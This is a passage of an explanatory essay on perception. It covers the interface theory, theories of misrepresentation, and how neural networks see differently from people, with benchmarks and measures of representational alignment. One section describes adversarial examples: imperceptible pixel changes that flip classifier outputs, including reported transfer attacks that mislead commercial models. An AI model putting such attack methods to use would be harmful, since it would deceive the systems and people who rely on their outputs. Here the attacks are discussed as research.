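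The argument fails if perceptions can change with goals. An animal that saw a pool differently when thirsty than when hungry could have perceptions tuned to both drinking and fishing. Berke and colleagues reply that goals don't seem to alter perception in this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. But they acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how far this generalises, and present their conclusion as conditional on it. They also accept that the interface theory may be right about animals with few goals, such as a dung beetle with a single use for its ball of dung. And their simulations assume a world with ordered amounts, so they can't show that the real world has any such order.

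Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019), found that two senses can have a similar effect even when an animal has only one goal. He first reproduced Hoffman's result. With four signals and a payoff that peaked in the middle of the range, tuned signals had an expected payoff of 0.67, compared with 0.48 for the best order-keeping ones. He then modelled an insect loosely based on bark beetles, which use both smell and bark colour to choose a tree. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best smell strength was 0.2 on dark trees and 0.8 on light ones. The insect's sense of smell did not register bark colour, which it saw separately.

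Smell signals tuned to the payoffs now had an expected payoff of at most 0.44, compared with 0.66 for signals that kept the order of smell strengths. The beetle with order-keeping signals picked the weakest smell on dark trees and the strongest on light ones. Part of its lead came from this rule, because the beetles with tuned signals ignored bark colour when they chose. Even so, the model gives a reason for a sense to register what is there without assigning it a value, since the value of a smell depends on information that the nose doesn't have. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) makes a related argument about bees and bats, and concludes that their perception of space requires veridical internal models.

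### Does the interface theory undercut its own evidence?

Biologists learned about evolution by looking at fossils, finches and DNA. If these are only icons, it is unclear why anyone should believe in natural selection, which Hoffman's argument depends on. The Psychonomic Society commentary *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* concludes that the theory contradicts itself and ends in solipsism, the view that nobody can know anything beyond their own mind.

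Hoffman mainly answers that his argument needs only an abstract version of Darwinism. The mathematics applies wherever there is variation, selection and retention, whether or not DNA and organisms exist as we perceive them. This protects the theorems but not their application to people, which requires knowing that selection shaped human perception and what the payoffs were like. The evidence that payoffs often peak at intermediate amounts concerns water, salt and oxygen, which are also icons if Hoffman is right.

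He could instead argue purely from his opponents' premises. The abstract of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020) does begin with the supposition that perception involves inferring the state of an objective world. He would then be trying to show that people who believe in both true perception and evolution contradict themselves. If he succeeded, they would have to give up one of their beliefs, but it could be the belief that selection shaped perception in the way the theorems assume.

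A commentator, Hummel, raised a different worry, that if the theory is true, we can never know it. In the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash reply that no scientific theory can be proven true, and that theirs makes predictions that experiments could refute. This answers a demand for proof, but it doesn't explain how an experiment could be evidence about the world behind the icons when the apparatus and its readings are also icons.

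Prentner and Hoffman then propose that this hidden world consists entirely of interacting conscious agents. The theorems don't support that step. If perception reveals nothing about the world's structure, the theorems are equally compatible with almost any other kind of hidden world.

### What makes a perception wrong

We have to decide what a perception represents before we can judge whether it is true. Male jewel beetles in Australia try to mate with brown beer bottles, and Hoffman takes this as evidence that their perceptions are not veridical. Jonathan Cohen doubts this. According to Martínez's summary of Cohen's *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception* (2015), the beetle may correctly perceive a shiny brown surface, in which case its mistake is trying to mate with it.

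Prakash and colleagues reply that an error-correcting code can detect a corrupted message without knowing what the message means. But such a code works because its designer decided in advance which strings of symbols are allowed. Nobody made that decision for a beetle, so a theory has to explain where its standard of correctness comes from.

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. This makes error impossible. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small dark pellets that an experimenter throws past it. On this theory, the frog's visual state means "fly or pellet", so the frog is right about the pellet. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because every apparent mistake becomes another option in an "or" statement. Counting only the usual causes doesn't help much, because a laboratory frog may see more pellets than flies, and we would still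 want to say that the pellets fool it.

Fred Dretske tried to explain misrepresentation in terms of functions. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" still has the job its designer gave it, which is to indicate how much fuel there is, so it misrepresents an empty tank. In Dretske's view, an animal's internal state gets its job from evolution or learning, when the state comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates. The state can then misrepresent by occurring without the thing it is supposed to indicate.

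Dretske's own example shows how hard it can be to say what a representation's function is. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field. In northern seas the field leads them down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet can send them up to their deaths. The bacteria are then misrepresenting their surroundings if the function of their magnets is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but representing them correctly if the function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

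Ruth Millikan looked instead at the systems that use a representation. In her theory, a frog's visual state represents whatever had to be there for snapping to help its ancestors, and so for the mechanism to survive. Snapping helped because it put food in their stomachs, so the state means "frog food" and is false when a pellet triggers it. A representation doesn't have to be reliable to have a meaning. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because the occasional true alarm explains why beavers still do it.

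Other theorists describe the same frog differently. Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, who recorded from frogs' optic nerves in 1959, described a detector for accessible bugs. The philosopher Karen Neander argued that the state represents something small, dark and moving, since that is what the frog's visual system responds to. The choice between these descriptions determines whether the frog is wrong when it responds to a small, dark, moving object that isn't a bug.

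| What the state means | Who proposes it | Frog snaps at a pellet | Frog snaps at a poisonous fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly or a pellet | Nobody, but it follows from the simplest theory | Right | Right |
| Something small, dark and moving | Neander | Right | Right |
| An accessible bug | Lettvin and colleagues | Wrong | Right |
| Frog food | Millikan | Wrong | Wrong |

Fodor thought evolution could not determine which of these descriptions is correct. Where frogs evolved, nearly all small, dark, moving things were edible bugs, so selection for catching one was also selection for catching the other. Neander and Millikan can each reply that one description explains more than the rest, but Neander's explains how the frog picks out its target, while Millikan's explains why snapping at it kept frogs alive. Function-based theories therefore allow for error but don't always settle what the error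 is about. They also imply that an exact copy of the hiker, created by chance a moment ago, would represent nothing, because its states would have no history. Millikan accepted this, but many philosophers count it against her theory.

If the tuned signals of the animal at the pools serve to mark water that is good to drink, the signal for the middle levels is true of an ordinary pool at either level and false of a poisoned one. The signal is partial because it doesn't distinguish between the two levels, but it isn't mistaken about depth unless the animal treats its two signals as a scale from shallow to deep. Hoffman rejects even this modest kind of truth. In Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), he describes perceptions as merely good enough to beat the competition, and veridical about neither the world nor fitness. But if a signal represents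 drinkable water and picks it out most of the time, it is true most of the time.

The hiker's impression is more open to challenge, because she sees the lizard as having a shape and a position. If the world has no spatial structure, her impression is false, however useful. Hoffman's case for this relies heavily on models with one payoff function at a time, but the hiker has many goals. According to Berke and colleagues, he and Manish Singh acknowledged in 2012 that the effect of several payoff functions was an open question, but their later work did not model it.

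## Where do machines perceive differently from people?

Evolution and a lifetime of varied goals shaped what the hiker perceives. A neural network learns to make distinctions through training, which adjusts its internal numbers to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Training tends to preserve distinctions that lower the loss, whether or not a person could see them. Engineers also discard some information beforehand, when they choose how to convert a photograph into numbers the network can process.

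### From a photograph to an answer

Suppose the hiker photographs the lizard and asks a vision-language model how many toes it has. Her phone's sensor has 12 million light detectors, each measuring only one colour through a red, green or blue filter. The phone estimates the other two colours from neighbouring detectors. The filters' sensitivities differ slightly from those of her cones, so the camera has slightly different metamers. The phone then compresses the file, usually by storing colour in less detail than brightness. Few people notice, because human vision also picks up less detail in colour than in brightness.

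Software often shrinks a picture before the model processes it, because larger pictures take more computing. If it reduces a picture from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 1,000 by 750, each new pixel averages 16 old ones, and a toe that was three pixels wide is now narrower than one. The hiker could lean closer to the leaf, but the model can do something similar only if it has a tool for cropping the original picture.

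The image encoder, the part of the model that processes pictures, then cuts the picture into square patches. For example, the encoder ViT-H-14 cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. Each pixel has 3 colour values, so a patch contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 values, which the encoder turns into an embedding of 1,280 numbers. This step doesn't have to lose any information, because the embedding is longer than the list of values it replaces. Later layers combine information from different patches, and many models merge neighbouring patches to reduce computation, which can blur small details or their positions.

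The encoder also receives information that the hiker lacks. She sees sharply only at the centre of her gaze, while the encoder gets every part of the picture at the same resolution. It gets exact pixel values too, so two greens that differ by one step out of 255 are different inputs, although they look identical to her.

Software processes her question separately, splitting the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and replacing each with a number that selects an embedding. The model therefore receives neither the shapes of the letters nor their sounds. It can spell "lizard" only if it has learned from other text which letters go with that token.

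Training determines what the encoder does with the pixels. Many encoders learn by matching pictures to captions, a method that OpenAI's CLIP made popular in 2021. In a simplified version with three captions, the encoder gives the lizard photograph a similarity score with each caption, *s*₁ for its own and *s*₂ and *s*₃ for those of a dog and a car. The loss is

−ln [e^(*s*₁) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + e^(*s*₃))].

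With scores of 4, 1 and 1, the fraction is 54.6/60 = 0.91 and the loss is about 0.1. Registering the number of toes would not reduce this loss, because none of the captions mentions toes. Registering the green background might reduce it, if people photograph lizards on leaves more often than they photograph dogs or cars there. Training the whole model to predict text has a similar effect, because it rewards registering visual details only when they help predict the words. In *AI's vision problem*, Robbins describes a more serious shortcut, in which a model that reads medical scans associates a disease with where the image came from rather than with visible signs of the disease.

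If the encoder has discarded the details of the toes, the model can't recover them by reasoning about the embeddings. It may still answer "five on each foot", because it learned that from text about anoles. The hiker's memory filled in the lizard's legs in the same way, and both methods fail when the particular lizard differs from what is typical, such as when it is missing a toe.

### Texture and shape

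According to Robbins, many vision systems would mistake a hairless cat for an elephant, because they rely on surface texture more than people do. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tested this idea with pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, chose it 22% of the time.

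ResNet-50 could use shape to classify pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues trained it on pictures with randomly swapped textures, its shape bias rose to 81%. With ordinary training, it had apparently relied little on shape because texture was enough. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) similarly distinguished the shape information a network contains from the shape information it uses to classify.

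The test may have exaggerated the difference. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the texture filled the background as well as the object, and often included recognisable contours. People also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have led them to think about shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Twenty people saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each, and networks classified the same pictures.

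When researchers used a filter to smooth away the texture in pictures, the image classifier ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut each picture into 36 squares and shuffled them, which destroys the shapes of parts but preserves texture, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. A network that relied on texture alone should have kept most of its accuracy after the shuffling. The 80% figure is weaker evidence against reliance on texture alone, because by the researchers' own measures almost the same filter left about half the texture in place. Newer training methods raised ResNet-50's score on the shuffled pictures to 62%, and networks trained on pictures with text came closest to people overall.

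Much of the remaining difference in the original test depends on fine detail that people barely see. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) slightly blurred the test pictures for a CLIP-type model that had chosen shape 60% of the time. Without retraining, the model then chose shape 96% of the time, the same as people. The blur resembled what the human eye and early visual system do to a picture shown for a fifth of a second.

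Blurring also made the model's mistakes more like people's. Wolff and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which is 0 if two observers are both right or both wrong on a picture only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always are. For example, two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree in this way on 68% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 80%, their error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Blurring raised the model's score from 0.28 to 0.37, while people scored 0.43 with each other. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average. So the model had been less like people partly because it used detail that helped it. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing times, when people can move their eyes and see more detail.

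### Learning labels or learning pictures

In earlier research, the image generator Imagen classified pictures by shape 99% of the time when used as a classifier. One explanation was that learning to produce whole pictures requires learning how objects are shaped. But Imagen also shrinks pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, and when Wolff and colleagues shrank the CLIP-type model's input to the same size, that model classified by shape 91% of the time. The earlier comparison between generators and classifiers had not separated the effect of training from the effect of image resolution.

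Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained the same kind of network on the same data with different objectives. Discriminative training rewards a network for labeling pictures correctly, while generative training rewards it for assigning high probability to realistic pictures. A number *α* set the mix, from 0 for purely discriminative to 1 for purely generative. In each of six comparisons, a mixture matched people best. The best *α* was about 0.3 for relying on the same parts of a picture as people do, and about 0.8 for reproducing their disagreements over ambiguous pictures. The networks' preference for shape rose with *α*, reaching nearly 70% in the best mixtures.

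An intermediate optimum is unsurprising on tests that require labels, because a network with *α* = 1 never learns to label anything. Better evidence comes from a test that needs no labels, in which people and networks judge which of two distorted patches looks more like an original. A network with *α* = 0.6 did best on it. The objective therefore seems to affect how human-like a network is, even when its input stays the same, but no single mixture was best on every test.

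### Predictive details that people can't see

A change too small for people to notice can reverse a network's answer, because many tiny effects add up. Suppose a network computes a category's score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding the results. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing every value by 1/255 in the most effective direction raises the score by

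150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

In a typical classifier, that multiplies the odds in favour of the category by e^5.9, or about 365. Real networks are more complicated, but similar changes work on them. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that the changes that cause these failures often contain patterns that really do predict the category, though many people had regarded the failures as meaningless glitches. They took small photographs in ten categories, altered each one slightly so that a network assigned it to a randomly chosen category, and labelled it with that category. A photograph of a dog with invisible changes might be labelled "cat", so to a person the labels looked random. They then trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

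The new network got 63% right, compared with 10% by chance and 95% for a network trained normally. In a harder version, every dog was labelled "frog", every frog "horse" and so on, so anything visible in the training pictures suggested the wrong answer. The network still got 44% right. It could have learned the correct categories only from the invisible changes, which must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of cats, frogs and horses.

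Ilyas and colleagues defined such patterns precisely. With two categories labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* of a picture *x* is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, so the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is non-robust if a small permitted change to each picture can destroy or reverse that relationship. The definition does not refer to people, and a non-robust feature can be a real pattern in the pictures. Two pictures that differ only in such a feature are metamers for a person but different inputs for the network.

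Later work narrowed the claim. Preetum Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial examples that fooled one network but taught a new network almost nothing, so some adversarial examples are glitches. Ang Li and colleagues (2023) found that non-robust features useful for labelling were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture. These features may therefore reflect a particular way of learning more than the structure of the world. The weakness persisted in large commercial models. Zhaoyi Li and colleagues (2025) used open models to alter pictures and reported success rates above 90% in misleading GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1. However, they changed pixel values by up to 16 steps out of 255, which people can sometimes see.

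Such changes can affect people too. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial pictures shown for less than a tenth of a second increased people's errors. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two altered copies of one photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two steps out of 255.

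Some of the image changes that mislead networks also affect people, but much less. A network may classify an altered picture of a vase as a cat, while a person still sees a vase and, when forced to choose, only leans toward "cat". Networks therefore do not use an entirely separate set of features, though people are not fooled in the same way.

### What networks treat as the same

Networks also ignore differences that are obvious to people. Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2019, 2023) looked for such differences using model metamers, which are inputs that produce nearly the same activity as a natural picture or sound at a chosen stage of a network. They started with noise and adjusted it until the activity matched, then checked that the network gave each metamer the same label as the original. Then they asked people to assign each metamer to one of 16 categories.

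People recognised many metamers made from early network stages. Those made from the last stages of standard networks mostly looked like noise or meaningless patterns, and people's accuracy was close to chance (one in sixteen). The networks had learned to ignore differences between objects and noise that are obvious to people. Speech-recognition networks gave similar results with sounds. Training that reduced texture bias did not make the metamers much more recognisable, but training on adversarial examples did.

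Other networks, like people, often failed to recognise a network's metamers. This is evidence against machines sharing a single, non-human way of seeing. Each network seems to ignore some differences that other networks detect, perhaps because of its architecture or the details of its training.

A network can do well on photographs and still have such metamers, since nothing in its training required it to tell photographs from strange patterns of noise. The search also finds only some of the many inputs that match, and a search that starts from noise may tend to end near noise. The experiments therefore show that some matches are unrecognisable, but not that all are. Feather and colleagues (2025) instead look for small distortions to which networks differ most in sensitivity, which makes it easier to find differences among similar models. Making metamers requires access to a network's internal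 activity, so outside researchers can't run the test on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

### Between a duck and a rabbit

Adversarial pictures and metamers are extreme cases that researchers design around one network. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, used pictures that were unclear to people as well. They made 300 pictures by giving an image generator mixtures of the embeddings for "a duck" and "a rabbit", with rabbit making up between 30% and 70% of the mixture. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose duck or rabbit. Eight classifiers trained on ImageNet judged the same pictures.

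At one of the generator's middle settings, people became more likely to answer "rabbit" than "duck" once the mixture was 48% rabbit. The classifiers switched earlier, between 40% and 46%, and more abruptly. A network designed to resemble the primate visual system was no closer to people than the others.

Some of the bias towards rabbits may come from the available labels. ImageNet has three kinds of rabbit or hare, but its only duck labels are "drake" and "red-breasted merganser", so a brown female or a white farmyard duck may fit neither well. The classifiers' biases were smaller with elephants and rabbits, where the labels cover both animals better. The 50% point isn't neutral either, because it is halfway between two embeddings and not necessarily halfway between two appearances. The classifiers still differed from people on identical pictures, but the experiment can't fully separate differences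 in perception from the effect of the available labels. It also didn't test any vision-language models, which can answer in ordinary words.

### How well do current models see?

Recent models can solve difficult problems about charts and diagrams, yet they still make mistakes on pictures that most people find easy. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) examined GPT-6 Astra and other leading systems across computer vision and found that strong perception was increasingly common, but that there was more room for improvement on visual logic problems.

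*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) tests models on 388 questions that need little language or knowledge, such as following one line through a tangle or finding the shape that differs. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults. In a pilot study, it scored about 20 points lower than six-year-olds.

Some of these errors came from the way software prepared the pictures. *ResVision* (2026) changed how software resized images and let models inspect details without losing the surrounding context. Averaged over four models, accuracy on fine visual differences rose from 42% to 78%. Accuracy across all 388 questions rose from about 44% to 72%, as calculated from the reported scores. It improved least on following lines and paths, from 40% to 51%, so a better view was not enough for those tasks.

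The newest large test, *HumanSightBench*, is harder by design. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions, kept only those that three people had independently answered correctly, and then removed those that models already found easy. GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall of the eight models tested, at 65.6%, followed by Qwen-3.8-Max at 63.9%. Scores were much higher on some skills than on others, and scores on the same skill differed greatly between OpenAI's two models.

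| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% |
| Reading text exactly as written | 16.8% | 45.3% |
| Recognising individual characters | 19.6% | 53.9% |
| Tracing lines | 28.0% | 84.0% |
| Recognising mirror images | 50.0% | 79.7% |
| Recognising shapes | 61.9% | 89.9% |
| All questions | 37.2% | 65.6% |

These scores give a model credit if any of three attempts is right. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that was right 30% of the time would score 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Astra's accuracy on a single attempt must therefore be between about 30% and 66%. But removing the easy questions makes the models look worse than they would on a random sample of everyday pictures. If the researchers used older models to choose which questions to remove, the removal also exaggerates the improvement from one model to the next.

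Several of the errors resemble those people make when they replace details with what they expect. In one picture, a speech bubble contained the letters "cirto", but Astra and three other models read "Grito", Spanish for "shout". Other errors look less human. When asked how many rings matched the colour of a marked one, the four models gave answers from 16 to 171. The correct number was 106, and Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 on its three attempts. The models also mistook a panda hidden in zigzag stripes for a cat, a tiger or a fox. The wrong answers alone don't show whether the encoder lost the relevant information or a later stage failed to use it.

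A model's counting score can vary widely from test to test. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.4% for counting on PerceptionBench, but the same model scored 10.7% in three attempts on the counting questions collected by Su and colleagues. The difference presumably reflects which pictures the designers chose, so we can't infer from either score how often the model would miscount the eggs in a carton.

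The largest measured difference between people and machines is on tasks that require many separate looks at a picture. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes counting faces and connected shapes, three people averaged 96.1% on 85 questions. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, solved nine of them, and Claude Fable 5 solved three. GPT-6 Astra came out after these results were published in July, and its progress at tracing lines suggests it might do better. A person who loses count can look at the picture again, but a model that works only from its first set of embeddings can use only what the encoder kept.

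Newer models aren't better at every kind of perception. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested Gestalt grouping, the tendency to see separate elements as belonging together. Accuracy was 82.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 78.7% for the later Opus 4.8, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Concepts learned from words

Language models trained only on text can describe a flower's colour and smell without ever having sensed one. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) asked which parts of human concepts such models recover. They gave language models the same rating tasks that people had completed for about 4,400 words, then compared the answers. Some ratings concerned properties that don't depend directly on the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or familiar something is. Others concerned how much people experience it through sight, touch, hearing, smell, taste or sensations inside the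 body, and how much they act on it with their hands, feet, mouth or other body parts.

The models were most like people on properties that don't depend on the senses or movement, less like them on sensory properties, and least like them on properties related to movement. For example, text conveys how pleasant people find a flower better than it conveys how they handle it. Models that had also learned from images, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, were closer to people on properties related to vision. This fits the idea that images supplied information missing from the text. However, these models also differed from the text-only ones in size and in the rest of their training, which could also have contributed to the result.

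Text contains a good deal of information about what people perceive. Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to judge the similarity of colours, musical pitches, tastes and other sensations from written descriptions. The models' judgments correlated with people's and reproduced the colour wheel, as the judgments of Marmor's blind participants had. This doesn't conflict with the results of Xu and colleagues, since a model might know that orange is close to red without knowing how strongly people associate a particular word with touch or movement. A text-only model also has no senses or body through which to learn about objects, whereas a blind person still handles bananas and walks past stop signs.

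All these results depend on what the models wrote when asked, and those models are now old. Newer ones have had far more training on pictures, sound and video. None of that training includes the feeling of lifting a cup, so movement-related ratings would be the most informative to repeat.

### Compact categories and useful ones

People and language models also seem to group concepts differently. Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) compared embeddings from more than 40 language models with human categories from classic psychology experiments covering 1,049 items, such as kinds of bird and furniture. Clusters of the embeddings matched the human categories much better than chance. But the embeddings poorly captured typicality, such as people's sense that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin. Some small models designed to analyse text matched human categories better than much larger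 ones designed to generate it.

Shani and colleagues then scored both sets of categories with a formula similar to the one for memory:

complexity + *β* × distortion.

Complexity is the number of bits needed to say which category an item belongs to. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category, and *β* sets how much distortion counts towards the total. A lower total means a more efficient trade-off between compact categories and accurate detail.

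Suppose a model embeds each animal as a single number that reflects how aquatic it is, with a robin at 0, a sparrow at 1, a penguin at 8 and a seal at 9. People group the three birds together and leave the seal by itself. The birds' average is 3, so the distortion is (9 + 4 + 25 + 0)/4 = 9.5, and the complexity is 0.8 bits. Grouping the robin with the sparrow and the penguin with the seal gives a distortion of 0.25 and a complexity of 1 bit. With *β* = 1, the totals are 10.3 for the human categories and 1.25 for the alternative. The alternative is far more efficient by this measure, but someone who used it would be more likely to expect penguins to give birth to live young.

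Shani and colleagues found that language models' clusters scored better than human categories. They concluded that the models compress aggressively, while people accept less efficient categories that preserve richer and more flexible meaning. The comparison favours the models, though the conclusion may still be true. The psychology experiments supplied categories and typicality ratings but no coordinates, so distances such as that between a penguin and the centre of the birds have to come from a model's embeddings. The clustering method chooses groups that make those same distances small. Human categories would therefore probably score worse even if people compressed perfectly by some measure of their own.

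## Are human and machine representations becoming more alike?

Embeddings give a network's concepts coordinates, which human categories lack, but the coordinates of two networks are hard to compare directly. One network may represent a picture with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and the tenth number in one list does not correspond to the tenth in the other. Even if engineers train the same network twice on the same data, different random starting values will give "lizard" different numbers each time. The relations between items can still match. For example, "lizard" may be closer to "dog" than to "leaf" in both networks. Researchers therefore use these relations to measure representational alignment, the degree to which two systems represent the same items in the same way.

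### Comparing relations between items

Suppose people rate how similar three things are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model's embeddings give similarities on the same scale.

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Lizard and leaf | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Dog and leaf | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the odd-one-out task, a person or model sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. To get a model's answer, researchers find the pair it represents as most similar and take the third item. In this example, people pick the leaf and the model picks the dog, perhaps because the model gives more weight to green. If both chose at random, they would agree a third of the time.

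Representational similarity analysis uses the whole table. Researchers list the similarity of every pair in each system and correlate the two lists, often using ranks instead of the raw numbers. From most to least similar, the pairs rank 1, 2, 3 for people and 2, 1, 3 for the model. With *m* pairs and a difference in rank of *δ* for each pair, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × Σ*δ*² / [*m*(*m*² − 1)] = 1 − 6 × (1 + 1 + 0) / (3 × 8) = 0.5.

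An ordinary correlation of the same ratings is only 0.04, because it also depends on how large the differences are. The method works for any two systems that can each produce such a table. For example, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a study by Cichy and colleagues that compared recordings from human brains with those from single neurons in macaques. The tables for the same 92 pictures were correlated, although nobody could say which human neuron corresponded to which macaque neuron.

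Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local measure. For each item, researchers find the *k* closest items in each system and calculate what fraction of them the two systems share, then average over all the items. With *k* = 1, the lizard's nearest neighbour is the dog for people but the leaf for the model. The nearest neighbour of both the dog and the leaf is the lizard in both systems. The two systems therefore agree on two of the three items, giving an overlap of 2/3.

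Each item has only two possible neighbours, so even unrelated representations will often overlap. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that their expected overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *n* items, which is 1/2 here. We can check this by keeping people's table and assigning the model's three embeddings to the lizard, dog and leaf in all six possible ways. The overlap is 1 once, 2/3 twice, 1/3 twice and 0 once, which averages 1/2. Half of the arrangements do at least as well as the real one, so an overlap of 2/3 is no evidence that the model's representation is like people's. The same is true of the rank correlation of 0.5.

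The measures give different results because they compare different aspects of similarity. The odd-one-out choice depends only on which pair is closest, and nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on each item's *k* closest neighbours. A claim that two systems are "aligned" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the measure, the number of items and the score expected by chance.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

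In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues used nearest neighbours to argue for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Huh and colleagues treat photographs and text as shadows of one world, and suggest that a network could learn much the same model of that world from either.

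The main experiment in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" used 1,024 pictures and their captions from Wikipedia. Vision models processed the pictures, and language models trained only on text processed the captions. The experiment then measured how many of each picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model matched its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. Language models that were better at predicting text generally overlapped more with the vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also had more similar representations.

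The overlap was low. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA and got 0.135, or about 1.4 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours out of ten, so the two models have something in common. Huh and colleagues' scores reached about 0.16, and they left open whether this meant weak alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

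They expected convergence partly because few representations work well for many tasks at once. For a similar reason, selection in Berke and colleagues' simulations favoured perceptions that kept the amounts in order. Larger networks can also represent solutions that smaller ones cannot, so they are more likely to find the same good one. When several solutions fit the data equally well, training tends to favour simple ones, which narrows the choice further.

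Huh and colleagues also described an ideal case in which convergence is guaranteed. Suppose a network learns to make the similarity of two things *a* and *b* equal, up to a constant, to

log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))],

which is high when they occur together more often than chance would predict. If 20% of scenes contain a leaf, 5% contain a lizard and 4% contain both, the ratio is 0.04/(0.2 × 0.05) = 4, and its logarithm to base 2 is 2. A network that learns from captions will reach the same value if every caption mentions everything in the scene. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the ideal networks agree on every distance, which is a much stronger kind of agreement than sharing some neighbours.

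People leave things out of real captions, and what they leave out depends on what else is in the picture. Suppose 10% of captions mention a leaf and 5% mention a lizard, but people rarely mention the leaf when there is a lizard to describe, so only 1% of captions mention both. The two are then mentioned together 0.01/(0.1 × 0.05) = 2 times as often as they would be by chance, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 1. A network trained on captions would represent lizards and leaves as less closely related than one trained on pictures, however much data each had. Leaving out leaves at random would not have this effect. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that their argument holds only when both kinds of data carry the same information.

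### How size inflates similarity scores

Gröger and colleagues showed that some measures make larger networks look more alike even when they have nothing in common. One is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' tables of similarities among all the items. It shifts the values in each table so that every row and column averages zero, multiplies matching entries, adds up the products, and scales the total so that identical tables score 1.

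To see the effect, imagine two networks whose embeddings are unrelated lists of *d* random numbers. An item's similarity to itself is about *d*, whereas the similarity between different items is only about √*d* in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. When CKA multiplies the tables together, the products for different items tend to cancel out, but the *n* products for self-similarity all add up. The expected score is therefore about

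*nd*² / (*nd*² + *n*²*d*) = *d* / (*d* + *n*).

With 1,024 items, the chance level is 0.2 for random embeddings of 256 numbers and 0.8 for random embeddings of 4,096. Real embeddings are less random, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows with the width of the network. Nearest-neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on *k* and *n*.

Comparing more layers also raises the best score expected by chance. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network should match which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the best score. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 24 give 288 chances of a high score. If chance scores followed a bell curve and were independent, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble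 each other, so their scores are not fully independent, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

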